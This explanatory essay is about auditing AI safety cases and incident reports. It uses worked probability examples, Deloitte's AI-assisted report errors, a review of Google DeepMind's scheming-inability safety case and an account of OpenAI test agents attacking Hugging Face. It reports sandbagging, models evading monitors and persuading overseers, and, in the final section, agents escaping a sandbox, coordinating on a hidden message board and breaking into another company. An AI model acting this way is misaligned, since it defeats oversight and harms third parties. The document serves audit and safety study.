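For M, the simplest way to combine the two is to multiply them, though the Court did not tell judges to do so. Suppose releasing M with the dangerous capability would cause an average of 1,000 deaths. Correcting the miscount then raises the expected number of deaths from 27 to 40. Many regulators would want to know that, even though the probability is within the developer's limit either way. If the capability would cause only minor damage, the same correction might not be worth their time. The reasoning in *Basic* also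 casts doubt on the limit itself, since a 5% chance of a catastrophe is much harder to accept than a 5% chance of an inconvenience.

An auditor should therefore report both results. The correction test is better for deciding whether the evidence in the safety case justifies a release, while the influence test is better for deciding whether the developer should have told the regulator something. A regulator needs accurate information even when it would have reached the same decision without it.

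### The argument for the correction test, and three objections

The case for using the correction test to judge a safety case's conclusion has four premises:

1. A board or regulator should rely on a safety case only as far as its contents support its conclusion.
2. False statements provide no support, and relevant facts count even if the author left them out.
3. The decision requires a certain level of support, such as a probability of harm no higher than 5%.
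4. If the corrected safety case reaches that level, it justifies the decision despite the errors. If it does not, it fails to justify the decision.

The auditor should therefore judge errors by whether the corrected account still reaches the required level. If it doesn't, the developer would need better evidence to justify releasing M, though M isn't necessarily dangerous.

Many developers never state what level of support they require, and write only that a risk is "low" or "acceptable". Probable cause has no fixed percentage either, but judges can compare a case with many earlier decisions, while auditors of AI safety cases have few. The auditor can look for a limit in the company's own policy, or ask for one. If there is none, the auditor can publish the corrected figure and let readers apply their own limits. The change from 2.7% to 4.0% matters to a reader who would accept at most 3%,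 but not to one who would accept 5%. The developer should not be able to choose a limit after the auditor has found the error, because a company with a corrected result of 12.2% could then claim that it had always considered 15% acceptable.

Hindsight is also a problem, because after an accident an omitted warning looks far more important than it did among hundreds of other test results. The auditor should therefore correct the account as of the date it was finished. That means correcting a count that was wrong on that date, no matter how late the mistake comes to light, but not adding the result of an experiment that nobody had yet run. The same rule stops a developer from using a good outcome as a defence. Under *Franks*, finding the clothes and the knife could not validate a warrant that lacked probable cause without the false statements. Likewise, a year without accidents doesn't show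 that M's safety case was sound when the company relied on it. Later evidence is still relevant to the separate decision of whether M should stay on the market.

A developer might also complain that the auditor is substituting personal judgement for the company's. This is a risk because much of a safety case is opinion. An auditor who thinks the biologists were too optimistic, and replaces their 20% with 40%, gets a result of 6.9% and can reject the release without finding an error. The auditor should correct facts but keep the developer's method. Adding the two missing biologists is a correction because the developer had chosen to average the experts it asked. If the auditor would replace all ten biologists' estimates with their own, that disagreement belongs in a separate part of the audit report.

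An auditor cannot always separate facts from reasoning. If the developer had picked its experts because they were optimists, keeping its method would preserve the bias, and the auditor would have to challenge the method openly. How far the two can be separated also depends on how the argument is structured, which the next section covers.

### Harmless errors and unreliable authors

The correction test also assumes that the remaining statements are as trustworthy as before. This may be wrong, since someone who invented one result may have invented others that the auditor didn't catch.

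In *Franks*, the Supreme Court distinguished errors that cast doubt on an officer's honesty from errors that don't. In the earlier case of *Rugendorf v. United States* (1964), an FBI agent's affidavit contained minor errors about a man's connection to a meat business. The agent had got this information from others, so the errors did not suggest that he was dishonest. Franks's detectives, however, must have known whether they had spoken to his colleagues. The Court said that the allegation that they had misstated this put the integrity of their affidavit in question, however relevant the statements were. Even so, the warrant would survive if the rest of the affidavit showed probable cause.

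For a safety case, that rule may be too generous, because a small loss of trust can have a large effect on the result. Suppose a false statement elsewhere in M's safety case leads the auditor to think there is a one-in-ten chance that the developer would have reported a pass whatever happened in the test. The chance of a reported pass then rises from 0.1 to 0.19 for a dangerous model, and from 0.9 to 0.91 for a harmless one. The probability that M is dangerous rises from 2.7% to almost exactly 5%, which removes the whole margin even though the auditor has found nothing wrong with the test itself.

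A 2025 report by the consulting firm Deloitte raised this problem. Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations had paid the firm A$440,000 to check an IT system that automatically penalises people on welfare. The report was an assurance review that a government relied on, though not a safety case for an AI system. In August 2025 Christopher Rudge, a University of Sydney academic, pointed out that it contained false references. Tadros and Karp (2025) report in *Deloitte to refund government, admits using AI in $440k report* that the first version cited two nonexistent works, attributed to a law professor, a dozen times. It also contained a made-up quotation from a Federal Court judgment on welfare debts.

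In a letter to the Department of Finance, Deloitte (2025) explained that its staff had used generative AI to shorten a summary of the court case and to complete citations. Staff had checked the output but missed some errors. The reissued September report, *Targeted Compliance Framework* (Deloitte, 2025), states that the changes "in no way impact or affect" the findings and recommendations. The employment department also said that the report's substance stood.

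For the technical findings, this is plausible. Both versions describe poor documentation and undetected defects in the IT system, and Deloitte could have found those in the department's own code and records without relying on a law professor's work. Rudge argued that nobody could trust the recommendations because AI had done the core analysis. But using AI does not by itself show that the analysis was wrong, and the department had agreed to its use for analysing the code, although the first version of the report did not disclose it.

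The legal points are more doubtful. According to the invented quotation, officials must have evidence that a debt is owed. With the quotation gone, an auditor would need to check whether the real judgment supports the report's claims about the law. In Castanet's *Deloitte to partially refund Australian government for report with apparent AI-generated errors*, Rudge calls misquoting a judge the more serious error, because the report was in effect an audit of whether the department was obeying the law.

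Rudge also noticed that Deloitte had replaced single false references with five or more new ones. In the Hindustan Times' *Deloitte to repay Albanese government after using AI in $440,000 report*, he says this suggests the original claims did not rest on any particular source. He may be right, although a firm under scrutiny might also add references out of caution. Either way, the new references cannot show that Deloitte had support for those claims in July. As a court does with an affidavit, an auditor should first judge what remains of the original. The auditor should then treat the new support as part of a new version.

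Deloitte was in effect applying the correction test to its own work, and its client had reasons to be cautious about the result. In *Urgent response requested*, a set of letters and emails, the department's deputy secretary, Rishniw (2025), warned that the errors "risk undermining the substance and credibility" of the analysis and asked Deloitte to refund the final payment of A$97,587.11. Deloitte had also told the Department of Finance in a letter that it had informed her department of the errors' cause. Rishniw wrote that the firm had never mentioned AI, and asked it to correct the letter.

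Deloitte said its chief risk officer had overseen a comprehensive review of the report before the firm reissued it, but the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2026) records another corrected version in February 2026. Deloitte (2025) had already accepted, in an apology to the department, that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". That admission matters more than any single false reference because the same processes were supposed to catch errors in the findings too.

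The Department of Finance treated the errors as evidence about the firm. According to *Deloitte partner exits over AI error-riddled report* (2025), it wrote to every federal agency that had hired Deloitte in the past year to ask about the firm's work. It also asked Deloitte how it knew that similar errors had not gone undetected elsewhere. This concern proved reasonable in October 2026, when critics found invented references in another Deloitte report, a cost-benefit study of merging three universities in Western Australia. *WA seeks Deloitte refund over flawed AI-aided report* (Stanciuc, 2026) states that two costs in the study's appendix add up to A$659 million, but the study gave the total as A$399 million. The state government said it had been told, once again, that the findings were unaffected.

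An auditor can check that assurance by tracing whether Deloitte's model used the A$399 million total. If the model used the two costs separately and the wrong total appeared only in the appendix, the error is harmless under the correction test. If the model used the total, the merger looks A$260 million cheaper than it should. According to Head Topics' *Deloitte Banned from WA Government Work After AI Report Errors*, state officials accepted that the errors had not changed the findings but still suspended Deloitte from most state government work for three months. They also plan to re-examine the study's data, alongside new information, when they prepare the business case for the merger.

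## Re-judging a safety case after correction

The correction test is easy to apply when a safety case rests on one calculation, as M's did. Most safety cases are longer arguments in which some claims support others, so an auditor who finds an error has to work out which other claims it undermines. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) sets out a way of building and challenging such arguments. In 2026, outside reviewers used it on Google DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

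### Six steps

An auditor can re-judge a safety case in this order:

1. Fix the top claim and the decision it supports, including the version of the system, the setting and the period that the claim covers.
2. Map the argument as a tree, with the top claim at the top and the evidence at the bottom. Mark whether each claim needs all of the claims below it or only one.
3. List the defeaters for every claim, item of evidence and step of reasoning.
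4. Correct the evidence, as in the correction test.
5. Trace the effect of each correction upward to the top claim.
6. Build the strongest counter-case, an argument that the top claim is false or that the developer has not established it.

Re-judging starts with the top claim because a developer can defend a vague one against any correction. If M's developer claims only that M is "acceptably safe", it can answer each unfavorable fact by redefining that phrase.

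Mapping the argument often exposes a missing premise. The argument about expert guidance, for example, works only if M could not help an attacker in any other way. Bloomfield and Rushby would have the developer state that premise in the safety case as a "side claim" and support it with its own evidence. They want the lower claims to guarantee the higher one wherever possible, so that any doubt is about a particular claim rather than the inference. There can also be a gap between the evidence and the lowest claims. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* criticises a published template that links evidence directly to the claim that an AI system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks, with no argument to explain how the evidence supports it.

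Correcting the evidence can mean changing its wording. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a report that a system "passed N tests". Almost any system will eventually pass N tests if failures don't count, so the claim should be that it passed N in a row and that the testers saw no other failures. The developer that ran M's refusal test five times and reported only the last run could not have made that claim.

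When a claim depends on every component below it, small doubts add up quickly. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) examined a fragment of a cyberattack safety case with seven components, all of which had to hold. Assuming the components were independent, they needed 99.3% confidence in each to be 95% confident in the conclusion. If a correction then cuts confidence in one component to 80%, confidence in the conclusion falls to about 77%. They advise developers to prioritize defeaters by how likely each is to prove right, how much damage it would do and how much work it would take to resolve. An auditor with little time can use the same order.

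### Defeaters, and when to stop looking

Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish two kinds of defeater. A rebutting defeater is evidence that contradicts a claim. An undercutting defeater shows that the evidence for a claim is too weak or doesn't quite fit it, though the claim may still be true. For example, an unreported trial in which amateurs succeeded at the difficult laboratory steps rebuts the claim that M cannot replace an expert. If the developer turns out to have run its own trial on an earlier version of M, that only undercuts the claim.

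Papers classify defeaters differently. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) reserves "undercutting" for flaws in reasoning and calls a reason to distrust the evidence an "undermining" defeater. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) keeps the simpler division and recommends showing undercutting defeaters in the argument diagram.

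Nobody can remove every doubt about a complex system, so the goal of Assurance 2.0 is to leave no credible doubt that would change the conclusion. Lesser doubts may stay if the developer has examined them and consciously decided to accept them. This resembles the correction test, except that it covers possible errors as well as proven ones. The weak point is the word "credible", because Bloomfield and Rushby ask for a search thorough enough to persuade the people with a stake in the result, and reasonable people could disagree about when to stop searching.

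An auditor should therefore look closely at the doubts that the developer dismissed. *Defeater Cards* (2026) recommends recording why someone raised or dismissed each defeater, what assumptions they made and how badly it could damage the argument. It also warns of defeaters that inflate confidence. For example, a developer can make a safety case look well tested by listing twenty weak objections and answering them all.

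### Measuring what the evidence is worth

Evidence can fit a claim perfectly and still be worthless, if people would have seen the same thing had the claim been false. Confirmation measures compare the two possibilities. Let c be the claim and e the evidence. P(e | c) is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, and P(e | not c) is the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. The wartime codebreaker I. J. Good used the logarithm of the first divided by the second. Bloomfield and Rushby also describe a measure by Kemeny and Oppenheim:

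(P(e | c) − P(e | not c)) / (P(e | c) + P(e | not c))

The result lies between −1 and 1. Strong evidence scores close to 1, useless evidence scores 0, and evidence against the claim scores below 0.

In the previous section's worked example, the developer used pass rates of 0.9 for models without the dangerous capability and 0.1 for models with it, so the measure is (0.9 − 0.1) / (0.9 + 0.1) = 0.8. Correcting the miscount raises the second rate to 0.15, which lowers the measure only to 0.71, while correcting for the weak testing raises that rate to 0.5 and lowers the measure to 0.29. Adding the missing experts does not change the measure, because they affect the prior probability that M is dangerous. The measure therefore helps an auditor judge the test, but it cannot replace the full calculation.

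Bloomfield and Rushby think ratings such as "low" and "high" are usually enough for evidence, and they don't recommend putting numbers on most of it. They describe engineers who need to show that a tool for marking test results is reliable, and who have checked it thoroughly against the previous version of their system. That check is weaker evidence if the requirements have changed since then, because a tool that marks the new requirements wrongly could still have passed it. An auditor can ask about similar changes when a developer has carried over an AI test result from an earlier model.

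### Google DeepMind's argument

Google DeepMind's safety case, published in 2025, is about scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals that its developer did not intend. The argument has two parts:

- To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both stealth equal to that of the most skilled humans and basic situational awareness, which means knowing facts about itself and its surroundings and being able to use them.
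- Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities, judging by its results on tasks designed to stand in for real scheming.

If both parts are true, the model could not cause severe harm even if it were misaligned.

The reviewers reported their findings in April 2026 in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. Six people each worked about one day a week for three months, or roughly four person-months. They had little contact with Google DeepMind, which clarified the intention behind the top claim at the start and could comment on a draft near the end. To avoid influencing one another, they first read the safety case separately and wrote down their doubts, then divided up the detailed work. Bloomfield helped write the review, so its favourable verdict on Assurance 2.0 is not independent.

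The reviewers' first problem was that the safety case did not define "severe harm". In another paper, Google DeepMind had described it as incidents that significantly harm humanity and left the exact threshold for society to decide, so the reviewers had to choose their own threshold of losses above $1 billion, at least 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident.

The scope was also unclear. In the argument diagram, the model "could not" cause severe harm, while in the abstract it was "almost certainly incapable" of it, and the text mostly discussed harm through scheming. The reviewers understood that the company had deliberately chosen the broader claim because it assumed human oversight would prevent severe harm in any case. They could not tell whether "internal deployment" meant use within Google DeepMind or across Google, which has about 185,000 employees. They also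 could not tell whether the "model" included the tools, memory and other software that people would use with it.

The safety case covered the model's immediate successors for only four months, which had passed by the time the review appeared. The reviewers worried that even a short period needed more justification, because developers are actively trying to improve planning and situational awareness, which make a model more useful.

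### Sources and counter-examples

The reviewers next examined the claim that severe harm requires both abilities. Google DeepMind cited two works as evidence of an expert consensus that a model would need at least basic situational awareness. One, a 2022 report by Ajeya Cotra, supports the claim that deliberate scheming requires some situational awareness but does not establish how much. The other, by Richard Ngo and colleagues, also discusses ways AI systems could go wrong without situational awareness, which Google DeepMind did not mention. The reviewers concluded that these sources support the weaker claim that situational awareness comes in degrees and is relevant to safety.

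They found a plainer fault in the evidence about stealth. The diagram cited "threat modelling and examples" for the claim that humans under normal oversight cannot cause severe harm, but the paper contained neither. It had only a short passage arguing that oversight had stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging or taking over their companies. An auditor can confirm this sort of error just by comparing the evidence a diagram cites with what the paper contains.

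The reviewers also looked for counter-examples. On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. On August 1, 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million. In both cases, someone with access to an important system made a bad change without exceptional stealth, and the ordinary controls did not stop it.

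CrowdStrike is the better example, because Knight Capital's loss was less than half of the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold. Although both incidents were accidents and Google DeepMind was concerned with deliberate sabotage, the claim in the diagram makes no exception for accidents, so CrowdStrike rebuts it as written. CrowdStrike also weakens the inference about AI, because if a harmful change can get past the controls by mistake, a model might get one past them on purpose without being as stealthy as the most skilled humans.

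Nine of the eleven tests of situational awareness depended on the same insight, that the model could not finish its task without changing a configuration file, so the reviewers counted the eleven as about three distinct tests. They thought only two of the five stealth tests provided meaningful support. One measured how well the model could cover its tracks, and the other measured whether it could word forbidden content so that a monitor missed it. They judged that the results moderately supported the claim that the model performed poorly on these tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the abilities in real use.

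### How structure decides what matters

Whether any of these faults is material depends on its role in the argument. Google DeepMind had to show only that the model lacked either the required stealth or the required situational awareness, so each set of tests was a backup for the other. If, to use invented numbers, there were a 5% chance that the model had each ability and the two were independent, the chance that it had both would be 0.25%.

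| What the auditor finds | What would make severe harm possible | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| No error | The model has both abilities | 0.25% |
| The stealth tests are worthless | The model has situational awareness (assuming the worst about stealth) | 5% |
| Both sets of tests are worthless | The model has both abilities | Unknown |
| Severe harm requires only one ability | The model has at least one ability | 9.75% |

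If the stealth tests are worthless, the conclusion still holds, because the other tests indicate that the model lacks something it would need. But the conclusion now depends on those other tests alone, and the probability that it is wrong has risen twentyfold. A decision-maker who would accept a 5% chance of error could still go ahead, but one who would accept only 1% could not.

A flaw that affects both sets of tests is much worse. A model might sandbag, meaning it deliberately does badly on a test to hide what it can do. If Gemini 2.5 Pro did this throughout, its poor results would not show whether it had either ability. Google DeepMind acknowledged the possibility, but the reviewers found no argument in the safety case that ruled it out. The company could not simply reply that the model lacked the awareness to sandbag, because that is part of what the tests were supposed to show.

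The auditor doesn't have to prove that sandbagging happened. Suppose each ability still has a 5% chance of being present, but three of those five percentage points come from the possibility that the model has both and hid them. The chance that it has both is then at least 3%, or twelve times as high as when the two were independent.

The table's last row reflects another objection from the reviewers. They argued that a model with stealth but no situational awareness could still cause severe harm if someone put the information it needed into its prompt, and that a model with situational awareness but no stealth might persuade employees to relax their oversight. If they are right, neither inability is enough on its own, and Google DeepMind would have to establish both. The reviewers recommended rebuilding the argument that way. An auditor who checked only the test scores would have missed this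 problem, because the tests don't measure the safety case's most important premise, that either inability is enough.

### The counter-cases and the company's position

The reviewers developed three counter-cases to show that Google DeepMind had not justified its conclusion, without trying to prove that Gemini 2.5 Pro would cause severe harm. In one, they argued that the tests could not establish that the model lacked the two abilities. In another, they challenged the assumption that oversight of AI would work as well as oversight of employees, since AI can act faster and produce more than people can review. In Google DeepMind's own tests, models had swayed people's decisions 35–56% of the time without detection. In the remaining counter-case, the reviewers argued that testing a product is not enough without evidence about how the company controls updates, protects its tests and responds to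 commercial pressure.

Some of these arguments apply to almost every developer. For example, the reviewers wrote that outside testing alone cannot demonstrate the failure probabilities of around one in a billion that safety engineers typically require where severe harm is possible. That objection would count against any current safety case that relies on such tests, good or bad, so by the logic of confirmation measures it is weak evidence about the quality of this one. The repeated tests and the mismatched citations are more informative, because Google DeepMind could have avoided them. The reviewers said that the gaps they found reflected the state of the field.

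Two of the reviewers weighed the evidence with confirmation measures, which made them think carefully, but they found the outputs "not directly useful". The probabilities were too subjective and the tests overlapped too much, so the review gives verbal ratings instead of numbers. The team did not assess overall confidence because there was little point while serious defeaters remained. Many of its main concerns had already come up in the first unstructured reading, especially among members with more experience. An auditor with a week instead of three months could still learn a lot from several independent readings.

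Google DeepMind does not appear to have published a reply, and the review does not record any comments from the company on the draft. The reviewers listed about 20 defeaters and noted that Google DeepMind had already raised half of them, including sandbagging. The company had called its own defeaters important but maintained that the safety case would hold in the near future. The reviewers objected that it had neither estimated the risks nor explained why they were acceptable. This is a serious gap under Assurance 2.0, which requires a developer to give reasons for accepting a doubt.

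The company could also say that the reviewers held a research paper to the standard of a deployment decision. That would fairly answer some complaints, such as the lack of a formal hazard log, but it would not excuse a citation that fails to support its claim. The model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro also cited the safety case, which weakens this defence.

### Keeping a record of open doubts

A developer or customer that cannot resolve a defeater can change the decision. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) tried this in a role-play. An imaginary company, RobotCorp, makes robots that work alongside people, and its chief executive wants to use a coding agent based on Gemini 2.5. The researchers asked whether RobotCorp could rely on Google DeepMind's safety case.

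The team found significant defeaters it could not resolve. Google DeepMind's claim covered use inside Google under Google's own oversight, and RobotCorp could not assume that its oversight would be as good. RobotCorp also wanted to keep losses below $10 million, a hundredth of the threshold the earlier reviewers had used for severe harm. The team therefore limited the proposal to product developers and added new controls. Even then, it lacked the evidence to support deployment, so it asked instead whether RobotCorp should invest in developing the controls and gathering that evidence.

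The team collected the open defeaters and added a register of things that the decision-maker does not understand. Each entry records how well the decision-maker grasps the point and whether the decision depends on it. Someone who doesn't know how a test works internally may still be able to use its result. If the decision depends on something the decision-maker doesn't understand, they have to come to understand it, justify relying on someone else's understanding, or decline to decide. Barrett and colleagues also suggest questions for finding suppressed doubts, such as whether the authors have played down experts' disagreements or made the argument work only by narrowing the system's boundary.

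A register like this would show an auditor which doubts the decision-maker knew about and accepted. It has had only a limited trial, in which a small team worked on the scenario for 12 weeks, had little evidence that the new controls would work, and did not try out the tests it had designed for decision-makers. There is also a risk that a company will narrow its claim after the fact. If RobotCorp had already given the agent to the whole company, a revised safety case for a few developers would not justify having done so.

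### Defeaters written by AI

Listing defeaters for every part of a large safety case takes a long time, so researchers have tried using language models to do it. Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2026), in *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*, analysed 171 defeaters (the paper also gives 172) that GPT-4 had written for an earlier study. The defeaters concerned two industrial safety cases, one for a car's adaptive cruise control and one for the system that protects the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator at CERN. One defeater was that the collider's argument relied entirely on a single monitoring system to detect a dangerous loss of the particle beam.

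Two reviewers had scored each defeater from 0 to 2 on whether it identified what was wrong, where in the argument the problem lay and why it mattered. Rohlinger and colleagues measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

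| Part of the defeater | Cruise control | Large Hadron Collider |
|---|---|---|
| What is wrong | 0.383 | 0.167 |
| Where it is | 0.442 | 0.329 |
| Why it matters | −0.024 | 0.147 |

Agreement was lowest on the explanations of why a cruise-control defeater mattered, where the reviewers gave the same score to 42 of 75 (56%). But both gave most of the explanations the top score, so chance alone would have produced about 57% agreement. They agreed that GPT-4's explanations were mostly reasonable, but not on which ones were weak. That is a problem for an auditor, who needs to pick out the few defeaters that could overturn a conclusion.

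Rohlinger and colleagues then trained a program to do the scoring. On defeaters that had divided the reviewers, its average F1 score, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1, was 0.84 overall. Against either reviewer alone, it scored between 0.43 and 0.69. Its scores could not show which reviewer was right, because it had learned from both reviewers' judgements.

GPT-4 dates from 2023, and current models would probably write better defeaters, but that would not remove the disagreement between people. An auditor can use a model to add defeaters to the list, but should have at least two people judge each serious one independently and should report where they differ.

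### Do safety cases invite confirmation bias?

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, criticises safety cases for encouraging confirmation bias in the people who write them. She recommends trying to show that the system is unsafe, and the DeepMind reviewers adopted that approach.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments*, presented at the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, raises a related concern about "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that confirms a decision. Its three authors, from the University of York, complain that AI researchers often treat a system as safe because the developer has found nothing wrong with it at deployment. Aircraft engineers also run tests, but they rely as well on design decisions made throughout development to reduce the risk. The York researchers see a similar worry in an argument by Ryan Greenblatt,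 an AI safety researcher, who thinks that safety cases harm people's reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence.

They reply that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence. The developer starts it before building the system and keeps revising it until the system is retired, so worrying results can change the design. This would help only if the developer recorded those results as they appeared. A safety case started early but edited to look tidy before publication could be just as misleading as one written the week before release.

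Bloomfield and Rushby accept that confirmation bias is a danger. To counter it, they require developers to ask how likely the evidence would be if the claim were false, and suggest that a different team could write a counter-case. The York researchers are wary of a similar device, the "risk case", which argues that a system is dangerous. They note that the UK Ministry of Defence considered and rejected risk cases, and that the people who first proposed them meant them to replace safety cases. An opposing team can also be biased, because it needs only one strong defeater to win and may treat a remote possibility as decisive.

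The DeepMind review suggests that finding doubts is only part of the problem. Google DeepMind had itself published about half the defeaters on the reviewers' list, so it was not blind to contrary evidence. But it kept its conclusion without showing why those doubts were small enough to accept. An outside team can help by making the developer answer each doubt in writing before relying on the safety case. The reviewers recommended such an exchange, but their own project ended after one round.

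## Checking an incident report against the records

An incident report describes something that has already happened, so an auditor can compare it with records made at the time. The auditor first has the records preserved and builds a timeline from them, without relying on the report. The auditor then checks the report against that timeline line by line, compares it with accounts by people who have different interests, and interviews staff about the differences. The auditor also has to look for events that the report doesn't mention. An attack by OpenAI's models on another AI company in July 2026 left enough records and competing accounts to illustrate most of these steps.

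### What to collect

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, identify three kinds of information that investigators need:

- activity logs, including the agent's chain of thought, which is the reasoning it writes out as it works;
- documentation of the system, and access to it;
- information about the tools the agent used, such as a web browser.

Suppose an AI agent deletes a customer's files. The log should contain the command and the reasoning that led to it. The documentation should show whether the developer had told the agent to ask first, and the tool records should show whether it had permission to delete anything. An auditor who has only the log might blame the model for a mistake in its settings. Ezell and colleagues note that public incident databases usually lack sensitive material such as chains of thought, because companies contribute to them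 voluntarily.

These records cover what the agent did. To find out what the company knew, an auditor also needs its security alerts, staff messages and notes of decisions. In the Cruise case, staff messages showed that hours before the company filed its first report, employees had discussed the car's movement.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to exploit a flaw in a program and retrieve a hidden piece of text. OpenAI meant the agents to work alone and without internet access, but many of them used Artifactory, a server that supplied them with software packages, to leave messages for one another and reach the internet. Between July 10 and July 13, agents broke into Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. They used credentials they had found online and flaws in Hugging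 Face's software.

The public learned about this in stages:

- **July 16:** Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a break-in by AI agents, based on more than 17,000 logged events. The company doesn't yet know which model was behind it.
- **July 21:** OpenAI (2026) announces that the agents were its own.
- **July 28:** Hugging Face publishes a technical post-mortem, which Willison (2026), in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, calls extremely detailed.
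- **August 5:** OpenAI staff describe the agents' message board in a talk at the Black Hat security conference.
- **August 26:** OpenAI publishes a technical report and a shorter summary. On the same day METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, publish a 91-page investigation of the agents' behaviour.

### Rebuilding the timeline

Hugging Face's analysts recovered logs from a code sandbox the agents had used and matched them with the company's own platform logs. They counted about 17,600 actions between July 9 and July 13, according to a passage from the post-mortem that Schneier (2026) quotes in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*. They used open-weight AI models, which anyone can download and run, to decipher most of the attack code the agents had encrypted.

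An action recorded in two sets of logs on different systems is hard to dispute. But Hugging Face could reconstruct only the part of the attack that left traces in those logs, and most of the earlier evidence was at OpenAI. Fortune (2026) also reported that OpenAI contributed to the post-mortem, so agreement between the two companies is weaker evidence than if they had worked separately.

Comparing the August accounts line by line reveals several differences. In OpenAI's technical report, the narrative doesn't always match the table of key events. The report also differs in places from OpenAI's summary published the same day, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), and from Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

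| Point | Table in OpenAI's technical report | Another account |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest agent activity on Artifactory | April 20 | May 8 (narrative of the same report) |
| Rebuilt Artifactory server online | July 6 | July 8 (OpenAI's summary) |
| First message on the July board | July 8, 16:01 UTC | July 8, about 23:00 UTC (Wijk and colleagues) |
| Working credentials found on July 10 | 14 | 2 (Wijk and colleagues) |

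Most of these differences look harmless. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agent that started the main board had been creating test entries for about seven hours before it left a message, so OpenAI may have counted a test as the first message. Both accounts put the discovery of the credentials at about 9:40 UTC, and an auditor could settle the number by reading the message in which the agent shared the credentials. The date of the rebuild matters slightly more, because OpenAI resumed its tests on July 7, and someone who read only the summary's timeline could wrongly conclude that the company had restarted them on the old server.

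A more serious gap is that the report's table and the summary's timeline both omit an alert from June 27, though they include the security responses of July 5 and July 19. OpenAI states in the full report's narrative that a monitoring tool raised the alert. Responders traced it to ExploitGym agents that were using Artifactory as a message board, and on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. This was probably the company's clearest chance to prevent the attack, but a busy reader who relied on either timeline would miss it.

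### What OpenAI disclosed late

The June alert was one of three warnings that OpenAI described in August. In late May, an internal team had seen an agent using an earlier message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. On July 5, after the agents' activity crashed Artifactory, responders found that someone had gained administrator-level control of it and installed unauthorized software. OpenAI fixed the flaws it knew about, rebuilt the server and resumed testing two days later.

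OpenAI left all of this out of its July 21 statement. The statement looks like a half-truth, because it described the test environment as "highly isolated" 16 days after OpenAI's own responders had found evidence of a serious break-in to part of it. OpenAI could answer that it was describing the design, and that it had since rebuilt the server. But a reader would probably have concluded that the July escape was the first.

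Adding the warnings to the report also changes the lesson. On July 21, OpenAI wrote that the main lesson was that safety must keep pace with models' capabilities. A regulator who knew about the warnings in May and June would also ask why the company had kept running the test.

Another sentence in the statement is accurate but easy to misread. Just after describing the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI wrote that its security team "discovered this anomalous activity internally". A monitoring tool raised an alert about OpenAI's own systems on July 19. But in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, Willison (2026) worked out from the Black Hat talk that OpenAI connected the activity to Hugging Face only when it asked that company to cancel some stolen credentials and learned that they had already been cancelled. Three days before that conversation, OpenAI had contacted Hugging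 Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

The July 21 statement also left out the message board. According to the technical report, in the first hours of July 20 responders disabled 311 Artifactory repositories that agents had used for it. The responders may not have understood until later what the repositories were for. An auditor could check this in the responders' notes from that night.

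In OpenAI's defence, it called the findings preliminary and published them about a day after it had made the connection, when other companies most needed a warning. Nobody could expect a full history by then. The updates of July 28 and 29 also left out the earlier warnings, which is harder to explain. OpenAI did eventually publish the warnings itself, in a report that made the company look bad.

In its August report, OpenAI writes that the message board's existence was "not apparent" to the leaders who handled the July 5 incident, but its responders had identified a board on June 27. OpenAI doesn't explain why the information didn't reach those leaders. Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the report also omits the exact prompt, any code and the agents' real messages, although OpenAI's summary quotes a few of the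 messages.

Staff could answer some of these questions in interviews. An auditor should speak separately to the people who handled the June alert and those who led the July response, and ask each for the messages or tickets that support what they remember. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, several state attorneys general have asked OpenAI to preserve internal documents, and Alabama's has issued a subpoena.

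The old Artifactory server is also worth preserving because its data could show what agents were telling one another in May and June. OpenAI told METR that moving to the new server had erased the old messages, but OpenAI wrote in its own report that it had preserved the old server's storage. Both can be true if the new server started empty and OpenAI kept the old data.

### Six days at OpenAI

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They interviewed nine researchers and read about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, mostly with the help of AI. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the main message board to send more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. OpenAI's report gives neither agent count. The investigators also reached a different view of why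 the agents attacked, which the next section covers.

OpenAI chose the investigators' first set of about 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, so the set was a poor guide to what the other agents were doing. After the investigators pointed out the limits of their data, OpenAI gave them 1,196 transcripts from a simpler search for agents that had used the board, though they already had some of these. An auditor should always ask how a company selected the records it hands over.

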